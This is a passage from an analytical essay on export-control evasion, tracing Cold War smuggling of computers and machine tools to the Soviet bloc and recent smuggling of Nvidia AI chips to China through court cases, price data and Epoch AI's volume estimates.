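A studio can tolerate a few thousand people who never pay, because its income depends on what millions find convenient. A government that wants to keep a file from a particular hostile group can't settle for deterring most people, because that group needs to find only one copy.

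## Computers and machine tools smuggled to the Soviet bloc

Hardware is harder to spread than a file because smugglers have to move every unit across a border. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced computers, and the machines that make them, out of the Soviet Union. Soviet buyers got thousands of banned machines anyway, but Soviet computing stayed years behind. It is still debatable how much of that lag was due to the ban.

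### How CoCom worked

In 1949, Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. By 1985 its members were Japan and fourteen NATO countries. Its list of restricted goods covered weapons and many civilian products with military uses, including computers, machine tools and encryption.

CoCom had no treaty behind it. Its members agreed on a common list, and each government then wrote the list into its own law, issued its own licenses and prosecuted its own exporters. A government that wanted to approve a sale above the agreed limits asked the others for an exception. CoCom couldn't punish anyone, so a company that broke the rules faced only whatever penalty its own country imposed. IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the system, says that the United States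 set far tighter limits than its allies, who gave more weight to trade.

The United States also required foreign companies to get an American license before re-exporting American goods. Most CoCom governments saw this as an infringement of their sovereignty and refused to help enforce it. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study by the US National Academies, found that independent foreign firms submitted only about 10 percent of re-export applications. The rest came from American companies and their foreign affiliates. Most other foreign firms apparently didn't know about the rule or ignored it.

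American policy on selling computers to the Soviet Union dated from 1974. Gus Weiss, the White House official who ran the study behind the policy, recounts in *The Farewell Dossier* that the Soviet Union was too short of foreign currency to buy many computers. He expected it to spend what it had on the most powerful models, which were also the most useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. President Nixon therefore let companies sell somewhat better ordinary computers than before but banned sales of the largest.

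### What the Farewell documents revealed

In 1981, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French called Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet effort to collect Western technology. Much of what the public knows about them comes from a 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which describes two separate programs.

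One program served weapons designers, who asked for particular documents or a single example of a machine. A commission of defense ministers passed these requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors, with a budget of about half a billion rubles a year (roughly $1.4 billion). Between 1976 and 1980, the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their radar designers five years.

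The other program bought equipment in bulk for factories. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating silicon wafers. Over about a decade, Soviet buyers obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, though not all of it was under export control. According to the white paper, over 300 firms in more than 30 countries helped divert goods.

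Accounts of the collectors' success rate differ. The white paper says they met about a third of requests, wholly or partly, each year. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the 1987 study, says half were fully met over five years, and Weiss gives a figure of two-thirds to three-quarters. The estimates may differ partly because collectors could fill a request years after receiving it. The National Academies also warn that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors.

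About 70 percent of the Western items that the collectors obtained in 1981–85 were under export control, roughly the same share as in the previous five years, although Western governments had tightened the rules. However, intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for smuggled technology. Smugglers may have needed that price to cover frequent seizures, or capable smugglers may have been so scarce that they could charge well above their costs. The National Academies concluded that controls made smuggling more expensive but rarely stopped a buyer this determined.

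### Richard Müller's front companies

Richard Müller, a West German trader, began supplying the Soviet bloc in the early 1970s. At one point he had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States, many of them fronts. Between 1978 and 1983, he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet officials typically agreed on a deal with a trader like Müller in Moscow, where Western police couldn't watch them, and paid through a bank. The trader then chose the front companies, bought the goods and arranged the shipping. If customs officers stopped a shipment, they had little chance of catching anyone who worked for the Soviet government.

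Müller's best-known deal involved seven VAX computers made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. Soviet factories wanted them for designing chips. In 1983, his front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the computers in the United States, so the paperwork showed a buyer outside the Soviet bloc. The equipment then started toward the Soviet Union through West Germany and Sweden.

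West German customs officers detained some of the equipment in Hamburg on November 9, 1983, and Swedish officers seized more. The US Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan, wrote to the West German finance minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, to thank his ministry and customs service for their help. But the National Academies report that some of the equipment reached the Soviet Union. Müller got away for at least some years, and West Germany and the United States still wanted him in 1987.

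The seizures kept most of that shipment from Soviet factories, but Müller's earlier deliveries probably helped them more than seven VAXes could have. It is unclear what the factories made with that equipment, so the military damage is hard to judge.

### Toshiba's disguised milling machines

Müller concealed the buyer, while Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold directly to the Soviet Union and lied about what it was selling.

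In 1980, the Soviet Union was looking for machines that could cut very smooth submarine propellers. A smoother propeller makes less noise, which makes the submarine harder to track. Cutting the blades' complex curves takes a milling machine that can control movement along many axes at once, and CoCom banned selling such machines to communist countries. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* identifies the buyer as Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organization linked to the KGB.

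Toshiba Machine wanted the $17 million contract to supply machine tools to the Soviet Union. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg agreed to supply the computerized controllers that guide the cutting tools. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the two companies passed the machines off as a less advanced type to get them past Japan's trade ministry. A trading company called Wako prepared the false export permit application, according to WordDisk's *Toshiba Kongsberg scandal*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The Soviet Union received eight machines in 1983 and 1984.

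A former Wako employee reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985. Toshiba Machine denied it, and the case became public only in 1987. According to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*, an investigation commissioned by Toshiba found that people involved in the sale had silenced whistleblowers and burned records.

Toshiba Machine avoided the most serious charge because Japan's three-year limit on prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired before the police made any arrests. Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court instead convicted the company and two executives of supplying parts and software after the sale. In 1988, the US Congress banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years. Japan and Norway also tightened their export laws.

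American officials said the machines had done serious harm. *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (National Academies, 1991) states that the Soviet Union used them to mass-produce quiet propellers, which substantially reduced the US Navy's ability to track Soviet submarines and surface ships. Some in Washington estimated the damage at $30 billion. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) calls that figure exaggerated because it rested mainly on a claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines.

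Toshiba argued that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying so. But Soviet submarines had started getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, so the sale can't explain the whole improvement. The machines probably helped Soviet shipyards make good propellers faster and in larger numbers.

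### How far behind was Soviet computing?

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of equipment that Soviet buyers had acquired. The National Academies, however, judged in 1987 that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and was not catching up. In 1991, they found that the lag was at least as long in most key technologies. Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics.

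These estimates cover different technologies, so they don't show a trend. The Defense Department also wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to emphasize how much the Soviets had gained by evading them. Even the smallest estimated gap was large. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a country six years behind makes chips with an eighth as many.

### Why stolen machines didn't close the gap

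Complex machines need support after the sale. According to a 1985 memo in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, manufacturers keep fixing faults in hardware and software after a product's release, so customers need prompt access to new versions. The owner of a smuggled computer couldn't call the manufacturer, and a replacement for a broken part might have to be smuggled too. Some smugglers therefore installed and serviced the equipment themselves. Providing support gives the authorities another chance to catch a seller whose first shipment they missed. Toshiba Machine's customers needed parts and software after delivery, and supplying them led to the convictions in Tokyo.

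Smugglers also supplied too few computers to change the Soviet economy. A single computer could help a weapons laboratory, but equipping the country's factories and offices would take thousands. The Soviet Union couldn't afford to import that many even at the legal price, so it had to make them itself.

Soviet engineers often copied Western designs, including IBM's 360 computers and later the VAX. They also made a modified version of Intel's 8080A chip, called the KR580IK80A, and kept Intel's number in the name. American engineers knew about the copying and put a mocking message on a later VAX chip for whoever tried to copy it. Chronik der Mauer's *December 1983*, part of a German history of the Berlin Wall, shows the message.

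Engineers can't start copying a product until someone has made it. They then have to work out how to manufacture it, which they may not be able to learn from the product itself. As chips became more complex, copying one meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering each production step. The National Academies note that American companies needed considerable time to reproduce their own products at foreign factories, even with all the plans and equipment. Soviet engineers did not have that help, and Western companies moved on to the next model while they worked.

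Copying could also weaken a country's own research. The CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development* warned that relying on Western designs might hold back Soviet ones, though the CIA thought Soviet leaders considered the benefits worth the risk. The National Academies suggested that dependence on outdated Western equipment might have kept the Soviet Union behind or even widened the gap, particularly in computer science.

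The United States also tried to make stolen technology unreliable. In January 1982, Weiss suggested to the head of the CIA that American intelligence take Vetrov's list of what the KGB still wanted and supply products that would pass inspection but fail later. The CIA then planted faulty chips, turbines and factory plans. Weiss reasoned that the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet engineers would start to distrust everything their spies brought home. Buyers of encrypted phones faced a similar problem after the police revealed that ANOM had been a police operation. Weiss calls the program against the KGB a great success, but he proposed it, and it is hard to tell how much damage it did.

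The National Academies argue that losing a few units of most products would do little military harm, but that even a few pieces of "keystone equipment" could help a country produce large quantities of other hardware. One example is a precision grinder for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. Toshiba's milling machines were another, since each could cut many propellers.

### Soviet planning as the cause of the lag

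Export controls may not have been the main reason Soviet computing lagged. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, blames Soviet decisions and institutions. The Soviet Union completed continental Europe's first stored-program computer in 1951 and was the third country to put a computer into regular production. But by the mid-1960s, the American lead was overwhelming.

Goodman argues that Soviet officials saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation and didn't expect to need many. American companies already sold cash registers and typewriters to offices, and learned from those customers that computers could also handle business records. The Soviet Union had no comparable industry. It made perhaps 3,000 of its important M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years, whereas IBM built over 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

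Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them. The government also kept most of its specialists from traveling abroad, where they could have learned from Western colleagues, and political restrictions slowed the spread of what they did learn. The National Academies describe similar problems in the 1980s. Factory managers avoided new methods because they feared missing their production quotas, and secrecy kept laboratories from learning about each other's work.

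These problems explain why Soviet industry made poor use of the technology it had, but they don't show that export controls were pointless. Goodman notes that most West European computer makers also struggled to compete with American ones. Businesses there could still buy American computers, with parts, training and repairs. CoCom denied Soviet organizations much of that option, at least for advanced machines. Soviet planning was probably the main reason the country couldn't build competitive computers, while export controls and a shortage of foreign currency kept it from making up for this with imports.

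### What the controls cost

The controls also hurt the companies that obeyed them. *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a report by the economist William Finan for the National Academies' 1987 study, put the cost to the United States in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Finan did not estimate the cost to companies in other Western countries.

| Cost to American companies, 1985 | Billions of dollars |
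|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc and China | 1.4 |
| Paperwork and administration | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Sales blocked by refused licenses | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on exports and foreign sales | 0.5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the total came from lost exports to countries the controls did not target. Foreign customers could often avoid American licenses and re-export rules by choosing another supplier, especially for less advanced products. Finan considered the estimate conservative because it left out long-term effects. But lost sales overstate the loss to the economy, since some of the workers and money involved would have gone to other uses. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on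 high-tech exports*.

A 1985 study sponsored by the Pentagon estimated that approving 79 rejected applications to export important technology would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, and that NATO would have had to spend about the same amount to counter the resulting weapons. The National Academies doubted these figures because the study assumed that refusing a license kept the technology out of Soviet hands and that Soviet industry could have made good use of it.

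Even so, the National Academies supported export controls and wanted the government to focus them on the most important products. About 90 percent of license applications were for sales to noncommunist countries, and two-thirds were for products that CoCom members could ship to China without asking the others. Enforcement was just as unfocused. An American customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

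## Nvidia chips smuggled to China: routes, prices and volumes

American controls on AI chips are much narrower than CoCom's list was. They cover only processors above certain performance thresholds, a small share of the nearly one trillion chips sold worldwide each year. Smugglers have still sent these processors to China in bulk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate so far, concludes that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though the true share could be much lower or higher.

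### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department has changed its rules on AI chips several times, and smugglers' products have changed with them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exports of advanced AI chips to China require a license |
| October 2023 | The rules tighten and cover more chips |
| April 2025 | The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules, also requires a license |
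| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, but China then restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China |

Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 rule. Together, these chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. Some buyers seem to have turned to smugglers when that supply stopped. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in the next three months, according to TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation*.

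The December 2025 decision opened a legal route for one of the smugglers' main products. It didn't cover the B200 and B300, from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

The ban is one-sided, since selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes.

### An order from North Carolina to Shenzhen

Most of what the public knows about smuggling routes comes from prosecutions. An indictment contains only allegations, so it matters who has admitted what. The table shows the status of four important cases.

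| Case | What prosecutors say went to China | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | H100s and H200s worth $160 million, including failed attempts | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro, New York | Most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers that one company bought | One man pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty and one is at large |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips | Nine people charged |
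| Greg Lui, California | Servers worth more than $300 million | One man charged |

The legal supply chain for a chip usually starts at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Nvidia sells most of its products to well-known partners, including server makers, and these sell to data centers directly or through distributors.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, posed as an ordinary customer through a Houston shell company, Hao Global. He and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. In his first order, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 baseboards from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to court records cited by The Wire China, a business news site. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips, so the order came to about 480 H100s at $22,500 each.

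Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American customer, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November, a logistics company collected the chips from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork. Nothing in the court documents suggests that the company took part in the scheme.

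Hao Global's Chinese customers paid through intermediaries in several Asian countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million that originated in China. Hao Global seems to have put up little of its own money. In January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global sent it $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 more chips, worth $55.6 million. The Wire China found signs that a data center logistics company in Shenzhen controlled Fortune Global.

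This time Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. In February, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped the first shipment in Atlanta.

The smugglers then began to disguise the chips themselves. According to prosecutors, pallets of Nvidia chips went to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. Fanyue Gong, who owned a small IT company in the city, allegedly directed the work through a group chat. Investigators found five such shipments, which prosecutors say were sent to Canada declared as "adapters".

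In May 2025, BIS received a tip about chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Agents quietly removed them, and the smugglers assumed that someone had stolen them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom but wanted to check the goods first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data center company, allegedly organized a team to open the boxes and compare the SANDKYAN chips with photographs. The inspectors were satisfied, and the ransom arrived in a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came back with three trucks, agents detained the goods.

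Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million. Epoch AI, citing his plea agreement, counts 1,776 that probably reached China. The government seized Nvidia products and cash worth more than $50 million. It announced the operation on the same day in December 2025 that Trump approved sales of the H200, one of the two models Hsu had smuggled.

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

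The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Wally Liaw; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom they call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) what to order from Super Micro. The servers, many assembled in the United States, went first to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

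Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they give a firm figure. For the rest, the indictment says that Company-1 couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how much Company-1 was buying, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases.

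Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the team was looking at nonworking copies of servers that had already gone to China.

Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared in December, when the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases. On December 18, the day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at Company-1's law firm and answered an officer's questions. The plan would have failed if the officer had switched a server on, so the smugglers must have expected the officer to check only labels and serial numbers.

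Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to November 12, requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. That could matter to Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

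### Charges in Taiwan and California

Taiwanese prosecutors describe a smaller scheme that also relied on insiders. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people over an order for 130 B300 servers, and a ninth over money that allegedly went missing from a distributor. Super Micro's Taiwan branch sold such servers only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to pass them on to customers in China. Orders of around eight servers or more also required a site inspection.

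According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the Taiwanese trading company Flying Tiger Tech obtained approval and declared that it would use all 130 servers itself. Prosecutors say false documents showed the servers going into a rented facility in Taiwan. A distributor, Albatron Technology, placed the order for Flying Tiger, which reportedly helped Flying Tiger avoid some of Super Micro's checks.

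Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong (Associated Press, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which were bound for a company in Japan, after noticing irregularities in their paperwork.

The 74 servers contained only about 600 chips, if each held eight. The case attracted attention mainly because one defendant is an Nvidia manager, the company's first employee known to face charges over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors call the manager, also surnamed Chang, the key figure and say he authorized the release of the chips.

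The eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery (Taipei Times, 2026). Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine defendants. Conspiracy to violate American export controls carries up to 20 years, so the expected penalty for similar conduct can depend heavily on where it takes place.

In the newest case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, on October 1, 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. The paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Chips going there did not need a license at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left, according to EconoTimes. The Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that many of these chips would need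 one. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

### Orders that failed

Companies' own checks have blocked some suspected smuggling. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom American authorities accused in March 2026 of conspiring to smuggle chips through Thailand. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, about 600 of which contained chips that needed a license for export to China. An unnamed company's compliance controls stopped that order and a second one for 500 servers.

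The three men weren't especially careful. When Kelly drafted a message to attract partners, Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Kelly answered that they had already told other people. In the group chat, Kelly said another company had a convincing website and financial records, and English said that weeks earlier he had faked his own.

Prosecutors say two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, called Janford Realtor, which never completed a property deal. They allegedly got 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s.

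These cases are not a representative sample. Prosecutors learn about smugglers who leave written evidence, attract informers or order so much that someone asks questions. More careful smugglers may use other methods, and their shipments don't appear in any indictment.

### Missing chips and trade records

Investigators can also look for smuggling by comparing what a company bought with what it still has. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

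The inventory gap of 50,000 chips doesn't prove that a crime took place, since some of the chips could have been in storage or on their way to a data center. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Megaspeed's complicated ownership and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show where the chips are. Megaspeed appears to be a different company from Company-1 in the Super Micro case.

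C4ADS also searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

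The 50 shipments were worth about 0.5% as much as Company-1's orders. But C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so it missed any that smugglers declared as something else, such as "adapters". Its totals are therefore a poor guide to volume. They are more useful as evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors. The university contracts also suggest that some Chinese buyers see little need to hide their purchases.

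### What smuggled chips cost in China

Chinese dealers also operate fairly openly. In 2025, the Financial Times found them advertising banned chips on social media and offering to show customers how easily the equipment plugged into a data center. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Many sellers had a few dozen chips a month. One told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

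Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Prices in individual deals vary more widely. The first row below comes from the Financial Times, and the other two come from deals that Epoch AI lists under brokers' names.

| Sale | Approximate legal price | Price in China | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rack of Nvidia chips, mid-2025 | $326,000 or less | $489,000 | At least 50% |
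| About 2,000 chips, "Leslie Zhou" | $50 million | $103 million | 106% |
| 4,800 chips, "Mike" | $180 million | $230 million | 28% |

These markups are far smaller than cocaine's, as the break-even formula predicts for a product that is expensive to buy legally. If handling and expected penalties cost $50,000 per rack, as in the invented server example, a price of $489,000 would cover the loss of nearly one rack in four. But nobody outside the trade knows those costs, and smugglers may lose far less and keep the difference. Kelly promised millions in profit per order in his draft message.

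Prices also depend on what buyers can get legally. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, though Epoch AI couldn't tell whether demand recovered after China restricted imports. Approval of the H200 should reduce the premium on that chip if enough legal ones arrive, but it is less helpful to buyers who want a Blackwell.

Smuggled servers come without the manufacturer's support, as smuggled computers did in the Soviet Union. Nvidia says it doesn't service or repair restricted products and that building data centers from smuggled parts makes no technical or economic sense. But the company has an interest in playing down the trade, and buyers who pay 50 percent extra evidently expect the machines to work.

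Nvidia also dismissed as "tall tales" a May 2025 claim by the AI company Anthropic that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. A courier could carry only a few chips in these ways, and the large cases all involve ordinary freight with false papers.

### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply and then reach a Chinese buyer. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of the amount smuggled in 2024 and 2025, one from evidence of diversion outside China and one from evidence of resale inside it. The two estimates would match if both methods were perfect.

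The diversion estimate has three steps:

1. Add up the public allegations, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power, and ten smaller cases make up the rest.
2. Reduce the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also applies a general discount, treating the reports as about 80 percent accurate.
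3. Divide by the share of smuggling that journalists and the authorities have detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent.

A rough hand calculation uses the midpoints of the ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed, which reduces 282,000 to about 191,000. Multiplying by the 80 percent discount factor leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain number, which gave a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

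Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, based on newspaper reports and an earlier study. A dealer might sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raised the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban because one company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips then. Some Chinese companies arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI also assumed that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and scaled up the total to include the rest. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

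Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion side. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly what the AI company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is generally legal.

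### Why the range is so wide

The diversion estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for this rate, although a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. In the hand calculation, a 10 percent rate produces a total of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and an 80 percent rate produces about 190,000. These totals span nearly the whole range of the estimate.

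No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. The Super Micro case supports this, since one investigation uncovered two years of orders.

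But investigators may detect a different share of smuggled chips than of smuggling schemes. A company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers is more likely to attract attention than one that buys $5 million worth. If investigators have found most of the largest schemes, they may have detected well over a quarter of all smuggled chips, and the total would be lower than Epoch AI's median. An undiscovered scheme as large as Super Micro's would raise the total.

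The combined range may also be too narrow. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, so a high result in one can cancel a low result in the other. This reduces the uncertainty only if the errors are unrelated, but both estimates rely on some of the same newspaper reports and brokers. The low end of 290,000 deserves particular caution because it is higher than the low end of either separate estimate.

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024 by counting dealers. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, used that estimate as the starting point for its figures for 2025. The table gives central estimates, with 90 percent ranges for the totals.

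| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s and estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The evidence favors that assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular and most widely available smuggled chip in mid-2025, and the Super Micro indictment also describes B200 shipments.

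The three estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for its resale estimate. All three would be wrong in the same direction if, for example, reporters had counted the same dealer under several names.

Epoch AI's figures imply that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth to stricter rules, which gave buyers more reason to seek smuggled chips. It doesn't predict whether the trade will keep growing, because authorities have recently disrupted several large operations and the H200 decision has loosened the rules, at least formally.

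A large national total doesn't mean that any one Chinese company has many smuggled chips. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Operation Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply the 100,000 or more chips needed in one place to develop a leading model. He thought the smaller quantities they supply could still be useful to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military.

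Heim was talking about a scheme that involved about 7,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000, much closer to the scale he described, but the public record doesn't show how many buyers shared them. In February 2026, Reuters quoted an unnamed senior American official as saying that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on banned Blackwell chips.

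## How chip controls are enforced, and rented computing abroad

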